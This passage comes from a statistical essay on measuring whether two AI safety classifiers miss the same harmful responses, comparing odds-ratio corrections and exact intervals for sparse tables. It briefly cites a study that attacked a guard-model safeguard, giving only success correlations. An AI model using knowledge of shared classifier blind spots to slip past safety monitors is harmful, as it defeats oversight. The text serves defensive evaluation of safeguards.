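A zero is surprising at the conventional 5% level only if E is at least about 3, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. Reaching that takes about 1,500 harmful cases at Table A's miss rates and about 13,300 at Table B's. Möller and Ahrenfeldt's examples show how quickly the evidence accumulates as a study grows. In all of their smaller examples, 10% of the control group and nobody in the treated group has the adverse outcome. With 20 people in each group, the count is 2 events against 0, and a useless treatment would produce that zero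 24% of the time. With 200 in each group, the count is 20 against 0, which would happen by chance less than once in a million trials. They rightly object to researchers who see a zero and conclude that the study was too small to support any inference. Tables A and B are too small to establish complementary failures because E is low, not because the count is zero.

### How much one case can change

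With one joint miss, Table B's counts would be a = 1, b = 5, c = 5 and d = 389, and its odds ratio would rise from 0 to 15.6. Independent classifiers with these totals would have at least one joint miss, and so an odds ratio of 15.6 or more, in 8.7% of tests. The odds ratio alone would therefore be weak evidence that the classifiers share a serious blind spot.

An almost identical odds ratio is much more trustworthy when it comes from more joint misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tests Jev, a safety classifier that attaches a probability to each verdict, on 267 harmful responses. Jev confidently passed 30 of them. Llama-Guard-3, another safety classifier, confidently passed about 29, including 15 that Jev had also passed. About 3 joint misses would be expected under independence, and the chance of 15 or more is below one in a million. The odds ratio is 15.9, and it would have been 13.0 with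 one fewer joint miss and the same totals. So classifiers can share misses on this scale, and an operator would get little warning of it from Table B.

Phi is just as sensitive. On the better protected model, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked one safeguard, a classifier they call the guard model, in three runs over the same 100 harmful requests. They then correlated the successes in each pair of runs and found phi values of −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. Those values correspond to one, one and two successful attacks in the three runs, with one request succeeding in two of them. If no request had succeeded twice, all three correlations would have been about −0.01. Alotaibi and Ahmed average them to 0.226 but warn that the result is not a usable measure of reliability.

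### How many joint misses Fisher's exact test needs

Fisher's exact test extends the calculation above from zero to any number of joint misses. It holds both classifiers' totals fixed and asks how often random overlap would produce at least as many joint misses as the tester observed. That probability is the one-sided p-value:

| Joint misses | Table A's totals | Table B's totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 57% | 8.7% |
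| 2 or more | 19% | 0.27% |
| 3 or more | 3.9% | 0.004% |

At the 5% level, the result is significant with at least three joint misses in Table A and at least two in Table B. The estimated odds ratio at those minimums would be 5.0 in Table A and 49 in Table B, so a significant result from a table like B will nearly always exaggerate the dependence. The test is also much stricter in Table B than in name. Its true false positive rate is 0.27% instead of the nominal 5%, because one joint miss falls just short of significance and the next possible count, two, is far past it.

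A test's power is the probability that it detects dependence of a given strength. The next table gives the power of Fisher's test against odds ratios of 3 and 10, again with the totals fixed. The last two rows use the same miss rates as Tables A and B, but with enough harmful cases that we would expect five joint misses.

| Miss rates | Harmful cases | E | Joint misses needed | Power, odds ratio 3 | Power, odds ratio 10 |
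|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 4% (Table A) | 400 | 0.8 | 3 | 34% | 92% |
| 1.5% and 1.5% (Table B) | 400 | 0.09 | 2 | 2% | 15% |
| 5% and 4% | 2,500 | 5 | 10 | 85% | over 99% |
| 1.5% and 1.5% | 22,200 | 5 | 10 | 91% | over 99% |

A test set like Table A's would probably reveal very strong dependence but would miss an odds ratio of 3 two times out of three. One like Table B's would usually miss both. Failing to find dependence in Table B is therefore almost no evidence that the classifiers fail independently, since the test would miss dependence 85% of the time even if the odds ratio were 10.

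The sample sizes come from rearranging the formula for E. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of harmful cases needed for a chosen E is

n = E / (p₁p₂)

For independent classifiers, an expected count of five joint misses requires 5/(0.05 × 0.04) = 2,500 harmful cases at Table A's miss rates and 5/0.015², or about 22,200, at Table B's. Five is a convenient target because the usual approximations begin to work at about that count, and because independent classifiers would then produce no joint misses less than 1% of the time. Better classifiers require more cases, since halving both miss rates quadruples the number needed.

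A developer who is worried only about severe dependence needs fewer harmful cases. At Table B's miss rates, 2,400 would give 84% power to detect an odds ratio of 10. This is six times as many as in Table B but about a ninth of the number needed to expect five joint misses. All these figures depend on miss rates that the developer has to guess before collecting the data. If the classifiers turn out better than expected, the test will have less power than planned.

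### What happens when a tester drops tables with zeros

A tester who compares many pairs of classifiers will find some whose odds ratio is 0 or infinite. If the tester leaves those pairs out of the average, the remaining pairs are no longer a fair sample.

If two classifiers were independent in 100 separate test sets with Table B's totals, about 91 of the sets would have no joint miss. The other nine or so would each have an odds ratio of at least 15.6. Joint misses would average what independence predicts over all 100 sets, but 11.5 times that over the nine. With Table A's totals, about 57 of the 100 sets would have at least one joint miss, and joint misses in those sets would average 1.8 times what independence predicts. A single joint miss gives an odds ratio of 1.3 with Table A's totals, so if the sets with no joint miss are discarded, every remaining set in both groups points towards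 positive dependence, although the classifiers are independent.

The filter also changes which classifiers the average describes. If the tester pooled the two groups, 57 of the roughly 66 remaining pairs would come from the group with the higher miss rates. The best pairs, which an operator is most likely to deploy, would contribute very little to the published average.

Dropping tables can also make dependence look too weak. In the repeat of the handoff experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, cell b was empty, so the odds ratio was infinite. Dropping such tables removes the strongest associations. Van Smeden and colleagues saw this effect in simulations. Estimates from small samples normally exaggerate an association, but when there were only 6 or 8 cases of the rarer outcome, the average estimate fell below the true value after they removed the separated data sets. Removing as few as about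 5% of the data sets noticeably changed the results. With two good classifiers, however, the empty cell is usually a, so dropping tables will usually make dependence look too strong.

Discarding tables with zeros can also distort comparisons between statistical methods. Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies*, simulated fourfold tables of 50 people and ranked five methods of estimating the odds ratio, two of which can handle an empty cell. The ranking depended on whether they discarded tables with zeros for every method or only for the methods that failed on them. This choice could change the ranking even when only slightly more than 1% of the tables had a zero. One method ranked first partly because its estimates were slightly too low on ordinary tables and much too high on those with zeros, so its errors cancelled out.

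Wünsch and colleagues argue that a failed calculation is not a missing value, because there was never a value to observe, so filling in a plausible number is no better than discarding the table. They recommend choosing a second method in advance for tables where the first fails, and reporting how often the first failed. This seems right for comparisons of classifiers too.

Medical researchers have faced this problem more often than AI developers have. According to surveys cited in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, 30% of the meta-analyses in a sample of 500 Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical evidence) included a trial with no events in one group. Such trials correspond to Tables A and B, and researchers nearly always keep them in the analysis. *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* found 84 reviews from 2008 to 2011 that had such trials.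 Only one left them out, and 72 used a continuity correction or a variant of it.

Of the 54 reviews that had trials with no events in either group, 45 excluded those trials. The equivalent for classifiers is a test in which the second classifier misses nothing, so a and c are both zero and the odds ratio is 0/0. The table then contains no information about whether the second classifier's misses would coincide with the first's, so leaving it out of an average odds ratio does little harm. Simulations in *A comparison of seven random-effects models* support this, since excluding trials with no events in either group made a perceptible difference but did not alter any conclusion.

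If one classifier caught all 400 harmful cases, the table is still evidence that the joint miss rate is low, and a tester who drops the table loses that evidence. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* (Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene, 2007) points out the corresponding inconsistency in medicine, where researchers include trials with no events in either arm when they average risk differences but exclude them when they average odds ratios.

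## Adding a constant to the cells

The usual remedy for an empty cell is to add half a case to each of the four counts and then proceed as if the counts were real:

corrected odds ratio = (a+0.5)(d+0.5) / [(b+0.5)(c+0.5)]

The standard error also uses the corrected counts, so 1/a becomes 1/(a+0.5), and likewise for the other cells. The corrected odds ratio is 0.54 for Table A, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 9.3, and 4.6 for Table B, with an interval from 0.23 to 90. Although neither table contains a joint miss, Table A's classifiers now appear to share fewer misses than chance predicts, and Table B's appear to share many more. Both intervals include 1, so we can conclude very little from either table. A developer who looked only at the estimates would think the better classifiers, those in Table B, were the more dependent pair.

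### Where the half comes from

Smith and Beh (2012) report in *Measuring 'Risk' in Occupational Health Studies* that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane suggested adding 0.5 to every cell after calculating an odds ratio in a study of stomach cancer. He worried that another sample from the same population might contain a zero, which would leave the odds ratio undefined. He showed that adding 0.5 also reduced the bias of the estimate. Agresti (1999), in *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples*, credits the estimate to Haldane and the statistician Francis Anscombe, who both published in 1956. John Gart introduced the matching confidence interval in 1966 by modifying one that Barnet Woolf had proposed in 1955. Woolf's interval had no added constant, and he warned that his formulas stop working if any count is small.

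The correction has several names, which can be confusing. *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* (2025), a tutorial on effect sizes, presents it as a popular workaround for zeros and credits it to Frank Yates, but Yates's 1934 correction is a different calculation that adjusts the chi-squared test.

Adding Haldane's half to each cell makes the calculation possible when a cell is empty, and it also reduces bias. Any positive constant would make the calculation possible. There is a mathematical reason to choose one half for reducing bias, but it applies only when the counts are fairly large.

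### Why one half reduces the bias

Suppose that a count X has a true average of μ over many repeated tests. Some tests give a count above μ and some give one below it. The logarithm curve flattens as it rises, so a count that is 3 too low reduces ln X by more than a count that is 3 too high increases it. The average of ln X is therefore lower than ln μ, by about 1/(2μ). Adding a constant k to the count raises its logarithm by about k/μ. Putting the two effects together gives

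average of ln(X + k) ≈ ln μ + (k − ½)/μ

If k is one half, the last term disappears. The log odds ratio is made up of four such logarithms, so the same constant removes the leading bias from all of them. (When n is fixed, each count varies slightly less than this assumes, but the discrepancy is the same for all four cells and cancels out.)

Bakbergenuly, Kulinskaya and Morgenthaler (2016), in *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables*, give the bias for a single rate. If a classifier misses 10% of harmful cases, the uncorrected estimate of the log odds of a miss is too low by 4.44/n on average, where n is the number of harmful cases. With 400 cases, the bias is 0.011. Adding 0.5 to the counts removes almost all of it.

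The derivation assumes that X differs from μ by only a small fraction of μ. That is reasonable for an average count of 20, but not for an average of 0.09, where the count is nearly always 0 and a count of 1 is about eleven times the average. The next table shows how well adding one half works if X follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Averages here are on the log scale.

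| True average count | X + 0.5, on average |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% too low |
| 2 | 3% too high |
| 0.8 (E in Table A) | 29% too high |
| 0.09 (E in Table B) | 6.1 times too high |

The correction works very well at an average count of 5 and well at 2, but in Table B it introduces a much larger error than the one it was designed to remove.

Statisticians have long known that adding one half doesn't always work. *On the Bias of Various Estimators of the Logit and Its Variance* (1967) compared several modifications numerically and gave conditions for preferring one or another. Gart, Pettigrew and Thomas (1985), in *The Effect of Bias, Variance-Estimation, Skewness and Kurtosis of the Empirical Logit*, concluded that adding one half does not always reduce bias, and neither does subtracting one half, which David Cox had suggested for weighted regression. The best constant also depends on the model.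 Kosmidis (2009), in *On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias*, describes earlier work on fitting a trend across groups, which recommended a constant of one quarter for three groups and zero for more than three.

Kosmidis also objects that the result depends on how the tester arranges the data. Suppose the tester of Table B's classifiers recorded the 400 cases in two batches, added half a case to every cell of each batch's table, and then combined the tables. Every cell would gain a whole case instead of half, and the odds ratio would be 7.9 instead of 4.6.

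Bakbergenuly and colleagues show that when cases within a sample are correlated, as patients from one clinic might be, part of the bias remains however large the sample is. Test sets for safety classifiers can have this problem because they often contain many variants of the same attack. With a miss rate of 10%, 400 cases and a correlation of 0.05 between every two cases, the estimated log odds would still be about 0.22 too low after adding the half, so the estimated odds would be about 20% too low.

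### How half a case makes Table B look dependent

The corrected odds ratio for Table B compares the second classifier's odds of a miss on the cases the first classifier missed with its odds on the cases the first classifier caught. The first classifier missed 6 cases, and the second caught all 6. Adding 0.5 to each count gives 0.5 misses and 6.5 catches, so the odds of a miss are 0.5/6.5, or 0.077. The first classifier caught the other 394 cases, and the second missed 6 of them. The corrected odds for this group are 6.5/388.5, or 0.017. The ratio of the two odds is 4.6.

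Adding half a case matters little in a group of 394 but a lot in a group of 6. When a is zero, the corrected odds ratio is roughly the added constant divided by E. In Table B, only 0.09 joint misses are expected under independence, and the correction adds 0.5, over five times as many. In Table A, 0.8 are expected, so the added 0.5 is still below the expected count and the odds ratio stays below 1.

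The exact condition for apparent dependence follows from the formula. With a = 0, the corrected odds ratio is

0.5(d+0.5) / [(b+0.5)(c+0.5)]

which is greater than 1 when

(b+0.5)(c+0.5) < (d+0.5)/2

The condition holds for Table B, where the two sides are 42.25 and 194.25, but not for Table A, where they are 338.25 and 182.25. If both classifiers are good, d is close to n, so dividing both sides by n leaves roughly bc/n on the left and one half on the right. When a is zero, bc/n equals E, so a pair with no joint miss will look positively dependent if E is below about one half. The true threshold is slightly lower, because b and c also gain half a case each. With 400 cases, 13 misses per classifier (E = 0.42) give an odds ratio of 1.03, and 14 (E = 0.49) give 0.89.

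No other count in cell a would have given an estimate near 1 for Table B. When each classifier has six misses, the corrected odds ratio is 4.6 with no joint misses, 19 with one and 48 with two. If the classifiers are independent, the geometric mean of the estimate is 5.2. With Table A's totals it is 1.2, so the correction works fairly well there.

Adding a larger constant doesn't help at first. Adding the same amount to every cell moves the table towards one with four equal cells, which has an odds ratio of 1. Agresti calls this smoothing towards equiprobability. Table B's odds ratio rises well above 1 before it falls back towards it. It is 12 if the tester adds 2 to every cell, peaks at about 16 with 6, and is still 4.3 with 100. With 2 in every cell, the confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 67 and excludes 1, so the tester would report statistically significant dependence without having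 seen a joint miss.

Möller and Ahrenfeldt warn that the interval is sensitive to the constant, and that adding a whole case to each cell inflates the sample size by four, which makes the interval too narrow. They also object that half a case has no clear probabilistic meaning. For Table B, the sensitivity is the more serious problem because the constant determines nearly all of the estimate.

### Comparing many pairs of classifiers

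The error grows as classifiers improve, so it can change which pair appears most dependent. The next table gives the corrected odds ratio for pairs tested on 400 harmful cases, when both classifiers in a pair miss the same number of cases and never miss the same one.

| Misses by each classifier | E | Corrected odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.03 to 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.09 to 31 |
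| 6 (Table B) | 0.09 | 4.6 | 0.23 to 90 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 16 | 0.69 to 370 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 32 | 1.2 to 840 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 89 | 2.5 to 3,200 |
| 0 | 0 | 801 | 6.6 to 98,000 |

None of these pairs has a joint miss, but the odds ratio rises from 0.43 to 801. The last three intervals exclude 1, so a tester who used them would report significant dependence. That conclusion is absurd for the pair in the last row, since neither classifier missed anything.

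In a plot of corrected odds ratios against accuracy, more accurate pairs would therefore look more dependent even if every pair were independent. This error is harder to notice because more accurate language models do make more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions, so the result would be plausible. Averaging over many test sets doesn't help, because the error has the same direction in most of them.

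Something similar can happen in drug safety. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* (2026) looked for side effects reported more often than expected when patients take two cancer drugs together. Adding the half changed only one of the main classifications. The lower confidence limit for bronchitis, which had fewer than five reports in at least one of the groups, moved just above 1. A second method, which pulls sparse counts towards their expected values, did not confirm the signal. Across all 79 side effects that the second method could assess, adding the half left 76 classifications unchanged. It is more likely to matter in tests of good classifiers, because most of the pairs will have sparse counts.

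### Adding the half only when a cell is empty

Many researchers add 0.5 only to tables that contain a zero. This makes no difference for Tables A and B, which both contain one, but it changes how the method behaves over many tables.

Walter (1985), in *Small sample estimation of log odds ratios from logistic regression*, compared the two rules by listing every table possible with given sample sizes, calculating both estimates for each table, and weighting the results by the table's probability. This complete enumeration avoids the random error of a simulation. Adding the half to every table usually gave lower bias and lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value), so Walter advised against adding it only when necessary. He allowed for possible exceptions if a researcher already had good estimates of the two probabilities.

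*MorphoHELM* (2026), by contrast, adds the half only to tables with a zero, on the grounds that adding it to every table would shift the average odds ratio away from 1 when there is no association. This benchmark for machine-learning models that turn microscope images of cells into numbers uses odds ratios to measure how well a model groups images from the same biological class. If a class is small, all of its members may appear among the top results, which leaves a zero in the table and makes the odds ratio infinite. Earlier work had replaced these infinite values with the size of the whole comparison set, but the replacements were so large that they dominated the average.

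Enumerating the tables with Table A's totals supports this argument. If the classifiers are independent, the average odds ratio on the log scale is 1.23 when the tester always adds the half and 1.05 when the tester adds it only to tables with a zero. With Table B's totals, the averages are 5.2 and 5.1. They are close because 91% of the tables contain a zero and receive the half under both rules.

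### Jewell's added 1

Nicholas Jewell proposed in 1986 to add 1 to b and c and leave a and d as they are:

Jewell's odds ratio = ad / [(b+1)(c+1)]

Jewell was trying to reduce the bias of the odds ratio itself, whereas Haldane's half reduces the bias of its logarithm. Liu (2026), in *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, explains that the ordinary odds ratio is sometimes infinite because b or c can be zero, which makes its average infinite too. Jewell therefore calculated the bias only over tables in which neither was zero. Liu also notes that the statistician Becker disputed the correction.

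The different aims may explain why two accounts of Stephen Walter and Richard Cook's 1991 comparison of several estimators seem to disagree. Smith and Beh report that Jewell's estimator had the smallest bias, while *A Nonparametric Measure of Local Association for two-way Contingency Tables* (2012) reports that the log odds ratio with the half added performed well on bias and mean squared error. These can both be true if one result is about the odds ratio and the other is about its logarithm.

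Under independence, Jewell's corrected odds ratio averages almost exactly 1 over all the tables with Table B's totals, whereas adding a half gives estimates of at least 4.6. But Jewell's estimate is 0 in 91% of tests and at least 10.8 in the rest. The correction doesn't help with Table A or Table B individually, because a is still zero in both. Jewell's odds ratio is therefore 0, and its logarithm and standard error are still undefined.

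The result also depends on the order of the categories, as Smith and Beh point out. If a tester lists the second classifier's catches before its misses, the added 1s go to a and d instead of b and c. Converted back to the original direction, the odds ratio is then (a+1)(d+1)/(bc), which is 1.14 for Table A and 10.8 for Table B. Reordering the two columns moves Table B's estimate from no shared misses to very strong dependence.

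### Constants that depend on the size of the groups

When medical researchers combine trials, the treatment and control groups often differ in size. Michael Sweeting and colleagues proposed in 2004 that the constant should depend on those sizes. In the formula given in StatsDirect's *Meta-analysis Options*, R is the size of the control group divided by the size of the treatment group, and the researcher adds 1/(R+1) to both counts in the treatment group and R/(R+1) to both counts in the control group. The two constants sum to 1 and are proportional to the group sizes, so both are one half when the groups are equal.

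The groups for a pair of classifiers are the cases the first classifier missed and the cases it caught. The tester therefore adds (a+b)/n to a and b, and (c+d)/n to c and d. In Table B these constants are 0.015 and 0.985. The corrected odds ratio is 0.14 for Table B, which no longer shows the false dependence, and 0.054 for Table A.

This correction is clearly better than adding a half to every cell when the second classifier misses nothing. Suppose the first classifier misses 6 of 400 cases and the second catches all 400. The table contains no information about dependence, but adding a half to every cell gives an odds ratio of 61. Constants proportional to group size give both groups the same corrected odds of a miss, so the odds ratio is exactly 1.

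The confidence interval is much less useful. Its width depends mainly on the reciprocal of the corrected count in cell a, which is now 1/0.015. For Table B, the interval runs from about 0.00000002 to 1.3 million. The estimates also depend on which classifier defines the groups. Grouping by the second classifier's misses and catches instead of the first's changes Table A's odds ratio from 0.054 to 0.043.

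In simulations of medical trials, *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* found that adding a half and the group-size correction estimated an average relative risk about equally well, and both did better than adding 1. This doesn't settle whether the group-size correction suits classifiers, because medical trials rarely have groups as unequal as 6 and 394. Friedrich and colleagues tried the group-size correction on three published meta-analyses, and in two of them the results were very similar to those from adding a half. In the third, every trial had at least one group without events. Once they included trials with no events in either group, the odds ratio was statistically significant with the half but not with the group-size correction.

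Sweeting and colleagues also proposed an empirical correction, which bases the constant on the average effect in trials that had events in both groups. Friedrich and colleagues could not use it in their third example, which had no such trials. A developer whose test sets all resemble Table B could not use it either.

### Smoothing towards independence

Agresti recommends adding different amounts to the four cells, in the proportions that independence would predict. Each cell gains

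2 × (row total × column total) / n²

The four additions sum to 2, as they do when a half is added to each cell, but they no longer pull the table towards four equal cells. Most of the added weight goes to d. The addition to a equals 2E/n, which is 0.004 in Table A and 0.00045 in Table B.

He also changes the ends of the interval. If a or d is zero, the data are compatible with odds ratios arbitrarily close to 0, so he sets the lower end to 0. If b or c is zero, he sets the upper end to infinity. Without this change, adding one half to the cells gives an interval that excludes extreme odds ratios compatible with the data.

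Agresti tested the intervals by calculating their coverage, the probability that an interval contains the true odds ratio. For two groups of 20 and 10,000 random pairs of probabilities, adding a half to each cell gave an average coverage of 95.4%, but coverage was below 92% for 5.7% of the pairs and fell to zero for the most extreme. Smoothing towards independence and extending the ends of the interval gave an average coverage of 96.3%, with coverage below 92% for 2.4% of the pairs and a minimum of 86.3%.

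These are good results, but the tests covered groups of 5 to 50 with probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so most tables had reasonable numbers in every row and column, unlike Tables A and B. The smoothed odds ratios are 0.0045 for Table A and 0.0048 for Table B. They are close because the estimate is roughly 2/n whenever a is zero and both miss rates are low. More accurate pairs therefore no longer look more dependent, but the estimate now reflects only the number of cases. The interval runs from 0 to 130 billion for Table A, and its upper end for Table B has 38 digits. Both intervals contain the true value, but they are too wide to be informative.

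### A constant fitted to the table

Babu, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *Exact correction factor for estimating the OR*, looked for the best constant by simulation. They tried values from 0.005 to 2 and looked for the one with the lowest root mean squared error, which combines bias and standard error. In the main results the best value was 0.2 for up to 80 cases, 0.3 for 90 to 200, 0.4 for 300 and 0.5 for 500. They had expected it to fall as the sample grew. They then fitted a formula so that other researchers would not have to repeat the simulation:

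constant = exp(−0.399) × N^0.333 × p₁^0.350 × p₂^0.034

N is the number of cases, p₁ is the event rate in the group with the empty cell, and p₂ is the rate in the other group.

For a pair of classifiers, p₁ is the second classifier's miss rate on the cases that the first one missed. The developer wants to learn this rate, but its observed value is zero, which would make the constant zero too. Babu and colleagues suggest setting p₁ to 0.0001 instead. The constant is then 0.18 for Table A and 0.17 for Table B, and the odds ratios are 0.20 and 1.7. Setting p₁ to 0.001, the lowest rate in the simulations, would more than double the odds ratios, to 0.43 and 3.6, so the estimate of the dependence is sensitive to the developer's guess about it.

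The simulations also covered tables quite different from Tables A and B. The two groups were of equal size, and p₂ was between 0.30 and 0.60, compared with 0.04 in Table A and 0.015 in Table B. Because p₁ was never above 0.01, every true odds ratio was below 0.03. The formula therefore suits studies in which a cell is empty because the association is extremely strong. In one example, a comparison of 65 people with and without severe hiccups, low blood sodium was strongly associated with hiccups. The odds ratio was 320 with a constant of 0.5 and 836 with a constant of 0.2. With two safety classifiers, the empty cell usually results from low miss rates, and the concern is an odds ratio above 1.

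The corrections give these results for the two running examples:

| Correction | Added to the cells | Table A (95% interval) | Table B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.5 to each | 0.54 (0.03 to 9.3) | 4.6 (0.23 to 90) |
| One | 1 to each | 1.02 (0.13 to 8.1) | 7.9 (0.86 to 73) |
| Jewell's | 1 to b and c | 0 (none) | 0 (none) |
| Group size | (a+b)/n to a and b, (c+d)/n to c and d | 0.054 (0.000008 to 350) | 0.14 (0.00000002 to 1.3 million) |
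| Towards independence | 2 × row total × column total / n² | 0.0045 (0 to 1.3 × 10¹¹) | 0.0048 (0 to 6.5 × 10³⁷) |
| Fitted, with p₁ = 0.0001 | 0.18 or 0.17 to each | 0.20 (0.002 to 22) | 1.7 (0.01 to 230) |

The estimates for Table B range from 0 to 7.9, although the data are the same in every row.

### The case for the half

Defenders of adding one half can reply that this criticism misapplies the correction. Haldane and Anscombe wanted an estimate whose errors would average out over many samples, and Gart wanted a usable interval. None of them claimed that a single corrected odds ratio from a table with an empty cell would be close to the true value. *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios*, a note from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, collects references for the practice and quotes Douglas Bonett and Robert Price, who wrote in 2015 that adding one half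 minimises the bias of the log odds ratio.

The argument about bias is correct for large counts, but it doesn't justify adding one half to the cells here. Over all tables with Table B's totals, the estimate averages 5.2 when the true value is 1, so the errors do not average out.

The argument about intervals is stronger. If the classifiers are independent, the interval contains the true odds ratio 96% of the time with Table A's totals. With Table B's, it does so 91% of the time, because a single joint miss would give an interval starting at 2.6, above the true value of 1. If the true odds ratio is 3 or 10, Table B's figure is 98%. These results are decent for such a simple method and better than one would expect from Agresti, who considers the interval adequate only if odds ratios are below about five and the groups are not very unequal in size. He also observes that an estimate with little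 bias need not belong in the middle of the interval. Table B's interval, from 0.23 to 90, fairly reflects how little the developer knows, but the 4.6 in the middle comes almost entirely from the added half.

In practice, though, people do read the estimate, and software often adds the half automatically. Ades, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, report that RevMan, the program Cochrane reviewers had to use until recently, added it even when combining trials by a method that doesn't need it. They cite a study in which this changed about 30% of the odds ratios by at least 25%. In 2016 they wrote to the reviewers behind one affected estimate, which understated the benefit of antibiotics given during labour by a factor of nearly two. The reviewers replied that they weren't statisticians and had assumed the program's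 methods were correct.

A developer who has only this formula can still get a useful interval by using Agresti's rule for the endpoints. The interval is then 0 to 9.3 for Table A and 0 to 90 for Table B. For a pair of classifiers that caught every case, the rule gives 0 to infinity, where the formula alone would indicate significant dependence. The developer should report the interval without the corrected estimate, and not average or rank corrected estimates across pairs.

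## Estimates and intervals without an added constant

A developer can calculate intervals for Tables A and B without adding anything to the counts. The calculation uses the exact probability of every possible number of joint misses instead of a standard error, so it works even when a cell is empty. The 95% interval is 0 to 5.1 for Table A and 0 to 68 for Table B.

### A distribution with one unknown

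Suppose that each harmful case falls into the four cells with probabilities p_a, p_b, p_c and p_d, independently of the other cases. The probability of a whole table is then

n! / (a! b! c! d!) × p_a^a × p_b^b × p_c^c × p_d^d

Because the four probabilities sum to 1, this formula has three unknowns. Now consider only the tables with the same miss totals as the observed one. Write r for the first classifier's total misses and s for the second's. The joint misses then determine the other cells: b = r − a, c = s − a and d = n − r − s + a. Substituting these turns the product of powers into

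p_b^r × p_c^s × p_d^(n−r−s) × [p_a p_d / (p_b p_c)]^a

The factors before the bracket are the same for every table with these totals, so they cancel when we divide by the sum over all such tables. The bracket is the true odds ratio, usually written ψ. The result is

P(a = k) = C(r, k) C(n−r, s−k) ψ^k / Σ C(r, u) C(n−r, s−u) ψ^u

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of r, and the sum runs over every possible number of joint misses u. Statisticians call this the noncentral hypergeometric distribution. Its only unknown is the odds ratio, since the two miss rates have cancelled out. With ψ = 1 it becomes the distribution behind Fisher's exact test.

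For a table with no joint miss, the formula reduces to P(a = 0) = 1/S(ψ), where S(ψ) = 1 + w₁ψ + w₂ψ² + … Each weight follows from the one before it, starting from w₀ = 1:

w_(u+1) = w_u × (r−u)(s−u) / [(u+1)(n−r−s+u+1)]

This gives

Table A: S(ψ) = 1 + 0.877ψ + 0.341ψ² + 0.0781ψ³ + 0.0117ψ⁴ + …

Table B: S(ψ) = 1 + 0.0925ψ + 0.00297ψ² + 0.0000405ψ³ + …

Under independence, ψ is 1, which gives S = 2.31 for Table A and 1.096 for Table B. The chance of a zero is therefore 43% for Table A and 91% for Table B.

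### Conditional maximum likelihood

The conditional maximum likelihood estimate is the odds ratio ψ that makes the observed number of joint misses most probable, given the totals. In Liu's equation for it, the average number of joint misses under ψ must equal the observed number. If the observed number is 0, the only solution is ψ = 0, so for Tables A and B this estimate is no better than the ordinary odds ratio.

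When no cell is empty, the conditional estimate is usually a little closer to 1 than the sample odds ratio. For counts of 15, 4, 5 and 26, Liu gets a conditional estimate of 17.9, compared with a sample odds ratio of 19.5. If Table B had one joint miss, the two values would be 15.1 and 15.6.

The conditional estimate is also too high on average. Liu drew 50,000 samples of 100 people from each of three artificial populations of 10,000. The true odds ratios were 1.49, 3.36 and 9.33, and the average estimates were 1.63, 3.76 and 11.15, which are 9%, 12% and 20% too high. Liu adds that the inverse of the odds ratio would be biased in the opposite direction, but this can't be true in general. If the true odds ratio is 1 and both variables split the population evenly, the estimate and its inverse have the same distribution, so both average more than 1. Much of the bias arises because estimates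 can be far above 1 but never below 0.

Liu corrects the estimate by subtracting the amount by which the average estimate from bootstrap samples exceeds it. In a study of 3,988 young people, this correction lowered the odds ratio between being bullied and later depression from 1.92 to 1.90, based on the counts in the study's table. The correction excludes tables with an empty cell, so it can't help with Table A or B. Excluding them also makes good classifiers look more dependent than they are, as it does with the ordinary odds ratio.

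### The exact interval, step by step

Jerome Cornfield proposed the usual exact conditional interval in 1956. Its upper end is the odds ratio at which the observed number of joint misses or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the odds ratio at which the observed number or more would. When the observed number is zero, the lower end is 0, because every table has zero or more joint misses and so no odds ratio is low enough to be ruled out.

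The upper end is the value of ψ at which 1/S(ψ) = 0.025, or S(ψ) = 40, and it can be found with any spreadsheet. For Table A, S is 39.0 at ψ = 5.1 and 41.4 at 5.2, so the upper end is 5.14. For Table B, S is 39.4 at 68 and 40.8 at 69, so the upper end is 68.4.

These limits are easier to understand as conditional miss rates. Given the observed miss totals, an odds ratio of 5.1 in Table A would mean that the second classifier misses about 15% of the cases the first one missed, compared with 4% of all harmful cases. An odds ratio of 68 in Table B would mean that it misses about 39% of them, compared with 1.5% overall. The data in Table A therefore rule out very strong dependence, but the data in Table B do not rule out that the second classifier is of little use on the cases where the operator needs it.

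If the cases are independent, the exact interval contains the true odds ratio at least 95% of the time, whatever the miss rates are. In practice the rate is higher, because the number of joint misses is always a whole number. When the two classifiers' misses are independent of each other, the interval contains the true value 99.4% of the time with Table A's totals and 99.7% with Table B's. Agresti (2001) measured this effect in *Exact inference for categorical data*, using 10,000 random pairs of event rates for two groups of 10 each. The nominal 95% interval's coverage averaged 99.0% and never fell below 97.0%.

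The upper end of the interval rises with the number of joint misses, so it is lowest when there are none. With six misses each in 400 cases, it could not have been below 68. Before running a test, a developer can calculate this minimum from guesses at the two totals and see whether even zero joint misses would be reassuring.

Software can still calculate an interval when a classifier misses nothing, which leaves a row or column of the table empty. In this case, StatsDirect's *Confidence Interval for 2 by 2 Odds* correctly gives limits of 0 and infinity.

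### Mid-P and other shorter intervals

The mid-P interval counts only half the probability of the observed result. Agresti explains the half by starting from a test that multiplies this probability by a random number between 0 and 1. The test can achieve an error rate of exactly 5%, but nobody would use it in practice because its conclusion depends partly on chance. The mid-P method replaces the random number with its average, one half. For a table with no joint miss, the upper end now solves S(ψ) = 20, which gives 4.0 for Table A and 50 for Table B.

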